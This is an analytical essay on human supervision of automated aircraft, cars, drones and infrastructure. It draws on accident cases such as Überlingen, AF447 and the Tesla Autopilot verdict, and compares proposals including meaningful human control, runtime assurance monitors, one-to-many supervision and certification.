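On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height. One controller in Zurich was working two positions while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had degraded his radar system and disabled his main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

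The controller himself noticed that the aircraft were on a collision course 43 seconds before impact and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance computers, which coordinate with each other, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction and the cargo crew followed their computer's, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board died, including 52 children.

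The controller did not know what instructions the machines had given. The cargo crew reported that they were descending, but he was handling another aircraft and did not hear them. If he had said nothing, or if the Tupolev's crew had ignored him, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. Adding a person with authority but without the machines' information had made the system more dangerous.

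International rules used to be unclear about whether pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system or the controller when the two conflicted. Pilots must now follow the system even if a controller contradicts it. Once an aircraft leaves its clearance to do so, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it clear of other aircraft. The rules removed the human controller's power to intervene, and the responsibility that went with it, because that power had become dangerous.

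People blamed the controller first, although he had not chosen the staffing or the maintenance schedule. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the controller's employer, Skyguide, of negligent homicide. Unlike the Arizona prosecutors, the court looked beyond the operator to the people who had set the working conditions.

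### Autopilots, cruise control and the courts

Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, traced how American law dealt with earlier automation. In 1947 a military aircraft flew across the Atlantic and landed under automatic control while most of the crew played cards and read. Newspapers had been describing such devices as replacements for the pilot. Yet aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, and courts have generally upheld this. Courts even found pilots negligent for not using the autopilot, as in the case of a small aircraft that crashed in the wake of a jet.

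Manufacturers usually escaped liability. One maker of an autopilot component won its case because its manual had warned that crews might operate an unguarded switch by accident. Courts also held drivers responsible when they blamed their equipment. In 1969 a New Jersey driver, Milton Packin, contested a speeding ticket, arguing that his cruise control was driving. The court ruled that a motorist who hands a task to an automatic device is still driving.

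The rules also assume that people can react very fast. Under American guidance, once a pilot recognises a malfunction, the autopilot has to leave them three seconds to begin correcting it during a climb, cruise or descent, and one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang could find no study supporting either figure.

Liability for aviation accidents often fell on an airline, which could pay and could change its equipment, and much less on the pilot personally. A passenger injured when an autopilot malfunctioned won an appeal against American Airlines because the airline had to prove that it could not have known of or prevented the cause. In another case, an appeals court upheld a jury verdict against the aircraft maker Piper. The tendency to blame the pilot is clearest in accident reports and newspapers, which usually gave "pilot error" as the explanation even as machines did more of the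 flying.

Elish and Hwang expected this liability to fall on the people overseeing driverless cars. They wanted manufacturers to be strictly liable unless the companies explained to users how decisions pass between person and machine, and gave users adequate means to take over. Britain has since released the user-in-charge from responsibility for the car's driving, so lawmakers can reverse the pattern.

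### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the people behind it. The operator receives most of the moral or legal responsibility despite having limited control.

One of her cases is the Three Mile Island accident, in which operators throttled the emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, and a tank the operators used as a guide stayed full while the reactor lost its coolant. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. The operators made a bad decision based on the information other people had given them.

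The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is harder to judge. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it. The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to recognise. At extreme angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The two pilots' controls did not move together, so neither could feel what the other was doing. All 228 people on board died four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

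The crew could have recovered the aircraft, and good pilots are expected to know how. Elish shows that they were poorly prepared to do so because two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses. This reduces the blame they deserve, but it does not show that they had no control. The crumple zone idea is most convincing when an investigator can identify what the operator could not see or do, and weaker when people use it to excuse any operator who worked with a computer.

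She also gives a case in which no crumple zone formed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had identified the manufacturer's fault. The operator is more exposed to blame after a sudden, public disaster, when reporters can see who was at the controls and nobody has yet examined the design.

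### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

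The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on that road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these features were not customary in 2019. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false stops and rear-end collisions, and that the driver, McGee, had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. It argues that making Tesla pay for omitting further protection would discourage companies from offering any.

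The objection about false stops is reasonable. The objection about custom is weaker, because since 2017 Cadillac had sold a system that monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. Tesla's best point is about the accelerator, and it helps explain why the jury gave McGee twice as much of the fault as Tesla. But a driver who believes the car doesn't need supervision is more likely to reach for a phone. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported in September that the plaintiffs argue Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot.

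The case is now before a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

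Dividing fault between the driver and the company is better than blaming only one of them, whatever the court decides about the money, because McGee could have kept his eyes on the road and Tesla could have made it harder for thousands of drivers to look away.

### Accidents that crews prevented

These cases are all disasters, so together they make human supervisors look worse than they are. *Human-in-Loop Decision-Making and Autonomy* (2022) reviewed 26 aircraft accident reports and found that accidents rarely had a single cause. The most common contributing factor was a failure to follow standard procedures. A review of accident reports cannot show how often people prevented an accident.

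In October 2008, faulty data made the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 push its nose down twice over the Indian Ocean. The first dive threw people against the ceiling, and more than 100 were injured in the two dives. The crew regained control and landed at an airfield in Western Australia. Two years later, an engine burst on a Qantas A380 with 469 people on board and damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Five pilots spent about 50 minutes working through dozens of computer messages and deciding which to act on, then landed safely in Singapore.

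A third rescue, the day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, received almost no attention at the time. The same Boeing 737 MAX had the same fault, with a different crew and an extra pilot in the cockpit. The pilots switched off the motor that was moving the tail and flew on to Jakarta. Their report did not mention that step or the stall warning that had continued through the flight, and the next crew took off without knowing what had happened. The pilots on the first flight had controlled the plane, but their incomplete report prevented others from learning from what they did.

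NASA researchers led by Jon Holbrook tried in 2019 to estimate how many rescues go uncounted. Airlines made about 244 million flights between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. Human error contributes to roughly 80% of accidents, or about 310 of the 388. Crews deal with some malfunction on about 20% of ordinary flights, or about 49 million. That is roughly 157,000 flights with a managed malfunction for every accident involving human error.

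The ratio shows how much ordinary work accident statistics leave out, but it greatly exaggerates the number of rescues. Most malfunctions would not have caused an accident if the crew had done nothing, and software could have handled many of the rest. A company considering whether to remove its supervisors needs a narrower comparison. If the software makes a dangerous error on a fraction *f* of flights, the supervisor corrects a fraction *c* of those errors, and her own interventions cause an accident on a fraction *h* of flights, she makes the service safer only if:

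*c* × *f* > *h*

Suppose the parcel drone makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 flights and its supervisor catches half of these errors, preventing 50 accidents per million flights. If she causes ten, she is well worth having. If better software makes a dangerous error only once in a million flights, she prevents at most one accident per million and may still cause ten. She may also catch a smaller share of errors, since she now has less practice and less reason to pay attention. The company could remove her or limit her to actions that rarely cause harm, such as ordering a landing at a prepared site.

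Some engineers conclude that designers should either automate a task completely or leave it to people. Google decided similarly about its cars after judging that it could not solve the problem of handing control back to a driver. The formula supports that view only in some cases, because a supervisor is still valuable wherever the software makes errors that she can recognise in time.

### Having to justify a decision

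People who expect to justify their decisions may also make them more carefully. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students checked the computer's advice more and made fewer errors of both kinds. Making students accountable for other things, such as how fast they responded, did not have the same effect.

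This is the best argument that accountability can produce control, but it depends on what the supervisor has to account for. If a company asks her to explain why she let a flight continue, she has a reason to look at the landing field, but if it praises her for clearing alerts quickly, she learns to click through them. The students also had correct gauges to check, and a supervisor can't justify a decision well if her only evidence is the machine's own recommendation.

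A supervisor can also give the family under the route her reasons, which flight records don't contain. If she saw the marquee and judged that the drone would miss it, the family can ask why she thought so, and investigators can ask whether a competent person would have agreed. If she was watching 19 other drones and never saw the marquee, she has no reasons to give, and only the company can explain why she had so many drones to watch.

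### What a supervisor needs

A human supervisor has control only if she has time to act, some information that doesn't come from the machine, the competence to use it, a working means of intervening, and a manageable workload. She needs all five at once. For example, even a skilled remote pilot cannot control an aircraft if the communication link is broken. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires some of these conditions, including awareness of the tendency to trust the machine too much, but such awareness does little to relieve boredom. The company should test the supervisor under conditions like those of her ordinary shift.

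| Need | A test for the drone company |
|---|---|
| Time | Show her a blocked landing field without warning, and compare her response time with the time left before landing |
| Information | Give the drone a false position, and see whether she can detect it from another source |
| Competence | Have her handle unfamiliar failures in a simulator every few months |
| Means | Measure how often her commands reach the drone, including over the river |
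| Manageable load | Record how often a second drone needs her while she is dealing with the first |

Load is easy to underestimate. Suppose each drone needs her attention for two minutes in every hour, at random times. With 20 drones she would be busy for at most 40 minutes an hour, which sounds manageable. But when one drone needs her, the chance that at least one of the other 19 does too is:

1 − (29/30)^19 ≈ 47%

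With five drones, the chance is about 13%. Both figures assume the drones get into trouble independently. A sudden storm or a lost satellite signal could affect the whole fleet at once, and then even five would be too many.

Bainbridge warned that creating artificial failures to keep operators alert could make them distrust the system. Airports have a way to avoid this problem when testing luggage screeners. The X-ray machine occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, then displays a message saying it was a test. A drone company could similarly add false obstacles to a supervisor's screen, without making the drone itself less reliable, and estimate what share of real obstacles the supervisor would catch.

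If a supervisor catches few of the system's mistakes, the company should write its safety case as if there were no supervisor. She should still be accountable for watching television on duty, but not for missing an obstacle that a careful person in her seat would also have missed.

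## How do the proposals for limited autonomy compare?

A supervisor who misses most of the drone's mistakes adds little safety, but without her nobody can correct the drone. Engineers, philosophers and human-factors researchers have suggested at least seven ways to avoid choosing between weak supervision and none. The proposals differ most in what happens when the person in charge does nothing, perhaps because she is asleep, busy with another drone or out of radio range.

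### Meaningful human control

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it an influential definition with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows a fact only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Researchers once trained software to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, but it relied on snow in the background, so its answers were right only until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A drone's landing camera could similarly avoid occupied fields only because all the training pictures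 of them were taken in summer. Engineers would test for tracking by putting a person on a bare winter field and checking whether the drone lands somewhere else.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose the drone's engineers know that the camera confuses white marquees with snow, but assume the launch manager will deal with it. The manager accepts responsibility for the flight but believes the camera recognises tents. Nobody meets the tracing condition, even though the company has all the necessary knowledge.

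Neither condition requires anyone to be able to intervene during a flight, so Wednesday's drone could be under meaningful human control. Tuesday's drone might not be, if its supervisor doesn't know what its camera can recognise.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, turns the two conditions into nine principles for engineers. One is to distinguish "proximal" control, by people close to the running machine, from "distal" control, by designers, regulators and society. Engineers should map everyone in this chain and check that each has the knowledge and ability to act. They should also plan for distal updates, such as a regulator tightening the wind limit after a near miss, and proximal ones, such as a remote pilot learning from experience. Calvert adds redundancy, which the original theory lacked, so that a remote controller might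 serve as a backup if control by the user and the machine fails.

Calvert also counts learning by the machine as a proximal update. Such learning could undermine tracing, because an engineer who understood the software last month may not understand it after it has changed. A company that wants to meet the tracing condition would do better to freeze the software and have someone approve each new version.

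The main weakness of meaningful human control is that it is vague. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and remains mostly an academic idea. The idea of responding to reasons is also ambiguous, and Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve this ambiguity in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. Nor does the tracking condition settle whose reasons count when, for example, a company wants fast deliveries and a family living under the route wants to be left alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control of it, because the weapon does what she wants.

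The best reply is that a commander can have control and still act badly, and that her control is what makes her culpable. Lawmakers and regulators should decide which reasons a drone must respond to. If their list includes people on the landing field, other aircraft and emergency crews, engineers can test the drone's response to each.

### Limits and escalation

Schraagen used "bounded autonomy" to describe the limits that people already set for weapons. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, use it as a design for critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. They match four kinds of human oversight to different tasks:

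- Software acts without routine human involvement, as when it balances the load on a power grid within milliseconds.
- A supervisor watches and can override the software, as in predicting which equipment needs maintenance.
- A person must approve an action before it happens, as when engineers restore service after a failure.
- People set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation, and make the strategic choices in a crisis.

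A system can move from one kind of oversight to another as the situation changes. Under a supervisor, the software carries on unless the supervisor intervenes, whereas software that needs approval waits until someone gives it. Waiting is usually right for a power company, because reconnecting a line too soon could electrocute a repair crew. But a drone waiting over a town uses up its battery, so its request for approval needs a time limit. The drone might hover for one minute and then, if no one has answered, fly to the nearest prepared site.

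Escalation rules can be written as "if-then" statements, a method that Amoroso and Tamburrini developed for weapons and Calvert reviews. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the system will operate, and the "then" part sets the human control required. The parcel drone's company might decide that if the route crosses only farmland, the drone may fly alone, but if it crosses a school during term, a supervisor must be watching.

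Sharma and Pursiainen conclude from recent technical standards that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. This condition makes more sense when applied to the whole service rather than to each action, since an engineer can disconnect faulty load-balancing software. Applied to each action, it would contradict their first kind of oversight, because nobody can interrupt an adjustment that takes a few milliseconds.

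A threshold works only if the machine can detect that it has crossed it. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that crises often go beyond what the designers modelled, and that software may then do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They propose combining machines with people and training both through simulations and exercises, because people's judgement also worsens under stress. The company could also let others, such as the fire service or the weather office, trigger the escalation to human control, so that the drone need not detect the emergency by itself.

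### A monitor that overrides the controller

Runtime assurance builds on the runtime monitor, the simple device that could end the flight if the drone left its corridor. In runtime assurance, the monitor replaces or adjusts commands from a neural network or pilot when the aircraft is about to leave a safe region. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the monitor and its backup manoeuvre, which is much easier than verifying a neural network.

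One way to build such a monitor is with a control barrier function. This is a number, *h*, calculated from the aircraft's position, speed and attitude. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the boundary and negative outside. The usual rule is:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Here α is a positive constant, and d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the rule lets the aircraft reduce it. Suppose *h* is the distance to a boundary in metres and α is 0.1 per second. At 100 metres the aircraft may approach the boundary at up to 10 metres per second, at 50 metres at up to five, and at 10 metres at only one. It can get very close to the boundary but never cross it.

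A drone can slow down and hover, but a fighter jet cannot. It may still be on the right side of a boundary when it is already too late to turn. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, dealt with this by having a computer keep predicting what would happen if the jet began a level 180-degree turn at that moment. If the jet could complete the turn without breaking a limit, it still has a way out. The smallest margin during the predicted turn becomes *h*, and the monitor uses it to mix the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

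command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

The constant β sets how early the monitor intervenes. If β is 1, the backup supplies about 5% of the command when *h* is 3, 37% when *h* is 1, and all of it when *h* reaches zero. The F-16's ground collision system instead leaves the pilot in full control until the last moment and then takes over completely. Mixing the commands lets a pilot keep some control while flying along a boundary for minutes at a time.

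The team tested the monitor in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 tests over five flights. A human pilot acted as the controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. The limits were a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map, and forces between 0.2 and 4 times gravity. In one test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the map boundary while the monitor had nearly all the control.

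The jet never crossed the boundary or the altitude limits, but it exceeded the force limits by fractions of a *g* because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the monitor's model assumed. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. One test ended when the pilot took over from the monitor.

By the 3/*n* formula, 14 successes cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in five. The mathematical proof is much stronger evidence, but it applies to a simplified model that treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues point to drones and walking robots that have operated safely using even simpler models. They designed the monitor to supervise both people and AI, but in these flights it supervised only people.

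In the tests, a machine limited a person, which reverses the usual arrangement. If the pilot had been unable to switch the monitor off, the flight would have had a small zone without human control at every boundary. That would help a pilot who had blacked out, but it could kill one who had to cross a boundary to avoid another aircraft.

The backup manoeuvre is also a weak point, since a turn is safe only if the sky beside the jet is empty. Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance with other aircraft to future work. They can add it as another limit, because the monitor already combines several limits by using whichever has the smallest margin. But if there is a boundary on one side and an aircraft on the other, there may be no command that satisfies both limits. Somebody has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority, and that person should be accountable for the choice.

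### One supervisor for many vehicles

A supervisor with 20 drones that each need her for two minutes an hour has 40 minutes of work, but some of their requests will coincide. What matters for safety is how long a drone then has to wait. Suppose each drone sends about one request an hour, at random, and she spends exactly two minutes on each. If ρ is the share of the hour she is busy, queueing theory gives the average wait before she can start on a request:

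average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) minutes

| Drones per supervisor | Minutes of work per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 12 seconds |
| 10 | 20 | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 50 | 5 minutes |
| 29 | 58 | 29 minutes |

Going from 20 drones to 25 increases the supervisor's work by only a quarter but more than doubles the time a drone waits for her. The company should therefore choose the number of drones based on how long a drone can safely wait, not how busy the supervisor looks.

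Waymo already has many more cars per assistant. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants answer questions sent by the cars rather than watching them, and a car can reject the answer. The assistants cannot steer, and only a response team based in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A shared pool of assistants also handles requests better than one assistant for each group of cars, because whoever is free can take the next request.

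A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that help can be delayed when many cars need it at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a person a request for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that simultaneous requests created a backlog and that the delays added to the traffic jams. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them might have meant moving particular cars first, which is hard if assistants deal with each car separately.

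The arrangement is weakest in an emergency that affects the whole fleet, because requests are then most numerous and most urgent. Companies can reduce the number of requests, and Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo said it would improve its software for power cuts. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require proof that the cars could also handle an earthquake.

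A better reply is to make waiting safe. A taxi that stops at a junction is a nuisance, and can be a serious one if it blocks an ambulance, but a drone left waiting in the air can crash. A drone company would need enough prepared landing sites for the whole fleet and a single command that sends each drone to a site, so that the supervisor would not have to deal with 20 drones one at a time in a storm.

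Outsiders cannot yet check how well such arrangements work. US Senator Ed Markey questioned seven driverless vehicle companies, and none disclosed how often its remote assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey's office adds that every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. The office also found that companies set their own limits for safe communication delay. It wants much stricter safeguards for remote assistance where no safety driver is on board.

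An assistant who answers one question about a car she was not watching can fairly be held accountable for that answer, but not for the rest of the journey. The company decides how many assistants are on duty, so it should be accountable for how long cars wait for help.

### Share the task or hand it over whole

Amy Pritchett and the human-factors researchers Mark Young and Neville Stanton agree that people are bad at waiting for a machine to fail. Pritchett concludes that people and machines should work together more closely, while Young and Stanton conclude that they should not share such a task at all.

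Aerospace America reports that Pritchett wants engineers to judge automation by its teamwork as well as its technical performance. She says automation should announce what it is doing and why, ask for help when it nears its limits, adapt when the goals change and explain its plans in terms a busy pilot can understand. For example, one pilot might tell another that he will slow down if they hit turbulence, and Pritchett expects software to do the same. She would give it dull jobs, such as routine radio calls and system checks, so that pilots can keep practising their flying.

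A pilot who takes part throughout the flight already knows what is going on when something fails. Teamwork would also make her legal position fairer, because she would know the software's plan and could at least challenge it. American rules hold her responsible for the outcome however much she delegates, and Pritchett objects that today's automation acts on its own while the pilot has to answer for it.

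Software has to recognise when it needs help, which Pritchett says most automation cannot do. A neural network that mistakes a marquee for snow may be so certain that it never asks for help. Engineers can measure this by showing the network thousands of unfamiliar scenes and counting how often it asks before making a mistake. They should also count needless requests, since software that asks about everything would overload the pilot. Pritchett concedes that teams of people and machines are harder to design than machines that work alone. These teams also need a skilled person's attention throughout, which an airline can afford more easily than a parcel company.

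Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, would let automation cross the "cliff edge" from little control of a task to full control only once it is perfectly reliable. They make an exception for small parts of a task that need little conscious thought or are beyond human ability. For example, a car's traction control can work by itself, and so can the computers that pilots need to fly some fighter jets.

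Young and Stanton respond to the objection that waiting causes deaths by arguing that the same technology can help drivers without replacing them. Many rear-end collisions happen because drivers misjudge how fast they are closing on the car ahead. A car's sensors could warn the driver instead of controlling the speed, and better brake lights might do much the same more cheaply.

A warning works well for an attentive driver who misjudges a distance, but it does much less for one who is drunk or asleep. Testing also cannot demonstrate "perfect reliability." And if a machine goes straight to full control, people have had no chance to find its faults while they could still correct them. A company could reduce this last problem by running the software alongside a human driver, without connecting it to the controls, and comparing its decisions with the driver's.

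In 2023, Young and Stanton expected it to be several decades before automation could fully take over driving with no human to fall back on. By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week without a driver. Its cars still get advice from humans and operate only in approved areas, so they do not meet the principle's strict terms. But they do away with the arrangement Young and Stanton most wanted to avoid, in which someone inside has to be ready to take over. Waymo removed the driver one city at a time, so the principle is more useful if it applies to a task in a particular place instead of to driving in general.

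### Certification instead of control

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that people exercise their most meaningful control long before a weapon reaches its target. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), published in Technology and Society, supports her case with two disasters in which people were in control.

In 1994, American fighter pilots patrolling northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots could have held their fire, but under time pressure they mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The bombs hit the coordinates the CIA had supplied, but those coordinates were wrong, and the review process had missed the mistake.

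Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The makers and the military would have to prove by rigorous testing that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents, so that they face legal consequences for careless certification.

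For the parcel drone, someone at the company would certify each route and its conditions, and the manufacturer would have to prove that the drone recognises an occupied field more reliably than a remote pilot does.

Cummings herself identifies the main weakness, which is that engineers did not know how to test learned vision systems for mistakes in unforeseen conditions. She also called such systems deeply flawed at recognising objects, a judgement that looks dated given Waymo's injury record since then. The testing problem remains, as Waymo's repeated failures in construction zones showed. Her best answer is to certify machines only where there is little uncertainty. A Tomahawk cruise missile, for example, can hit a fixed, well-mapped building from more than 1,000 miles away without using machine learning. A regulator could likewise certify a drone for fenced landing sites but not for gardens.

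Calvert argues that certification is already part of meaningful human control, because tracing leads to the certifier, among others. This describes the theory fairly but plays down a disagreement between Cummings, who thinks a last-second override is often worth little, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which insists on timely intervention. The evidence on rushed human decisions supports Cummings when the person has seconds to act, but not when the person has several minutes and independent information.

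### The seven proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who can act? | When? | With what information? | What happens if that person does nothing? | Who answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Anyone from the designer to the user | Mainly before and between operations | What the system can do and whom it may harm | The system follows the reasons built into it | People who understand the system and their own responsibility |
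| Bounded autonomy | A supervisor, an approver or a crisis manager | When the system or an outsider escalates | Alerts and the system's condition | The system carries on, waits or uses its fallback | Whoever set the limits, and the approver for each approval |
| Runtime assurance | The monitor, and a pilot if there is one | Continuously | Measurements and a simplified model | The monitor still enforces the limits | Whoever chose the limits and verified the monitor |
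| One supervisor for many vehicles | The supervisor or a pool of assistants | When she is free | What the vehicle sends | The vehicle waits or uses its fallback | The operator for staffing, the supervisor for her own decisions |
| Human-autonomy team | The pilot and the software | Throughout | The software's explanations and the pilot's own view | The software continues with the agreed plan | The pilot, under American rules |
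| Cliff-edge principle | The person before the handover, nobody after it | Throughout, then never | Her own view, with warnings from the sensors | Before the handover, nobody does the task | The person before it, the operator after it |
| Certification | The people who approve the system and its use | Before operation | Test results and the planned conditions | The system stays out of service | The manufacturer, the operator and those who approved the use |

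Only two of these proposals keep the whole main task under human control. A human-autonomy team does so as long as the pilot is on board or has a reliable link. The cliff-edge principle does so until the handover, after which humans control none of the task. Both still allow small zones without human control for jobs such as traction control.

Bounded autonomy and one-to-many supervision shrink the zone, but how much depends on the circumstances, even if the law counts the supervisor as a remote pilot throughout. A drone that waits two minutes for a busy supervisor spends those two minutes in the zone. Requiring approval gives a person control over a decision, but not necessarily over what follows. For example, she may be unable to call a drone back after approving its launch.

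Runtime assurance limits where the machine may go, and certification limits which machines may enter the zone, but neither lets anyone intervene. A company can test any of the other arrangements for meaningful human control, and the arrangement may pass whether or not the zone exists.

The right choice depends on how quickly harm can occur, whether the machine can stop safely and whether a simple device can measure the danger:

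- A monitor suits fast dangers that sensors can measure, such as hitting the ground or leaving a corridor.
- Human approval suits slow decisions with serious consequences, such as reconnecting a power line.
- One supervisor can serve many vehicles if each can stop and wait.
- A team suits long, varied tasks in which unusual problems need judgement, such as flying an airliner.
- A complete handover after certification suits a narrow task that people can test thoroughly, especially if someone can correct mistakes later, as with the diabetic eye examination.

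The parcel company could combine several of these proposals. It could certify each route, use a monitor to keep each drone in its corridor, and give one supervisor a command that sends any or all of her drones to prepared sites. If she did nothing, each drone would continue within its limits and land by itself if it reached one of them. An engineer who understands the camera's weaknesses would have to approve each new version of the software and answer for that approval. Wednesday's drone would then be fully autonomous only when the link failed or the supervisor was too busy to respond.

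Combining a supervisor with a monitor creates a new problem, because the supervisor might order a drone to land outside its corridor while the monitor is keeping it inside. At Überlingen, two sources gave opposite orders and the crews had no clear rule about which to obey. The company has to decide before launch whether the supervisor or the monitor prevails, and make sure the supervisor knows.
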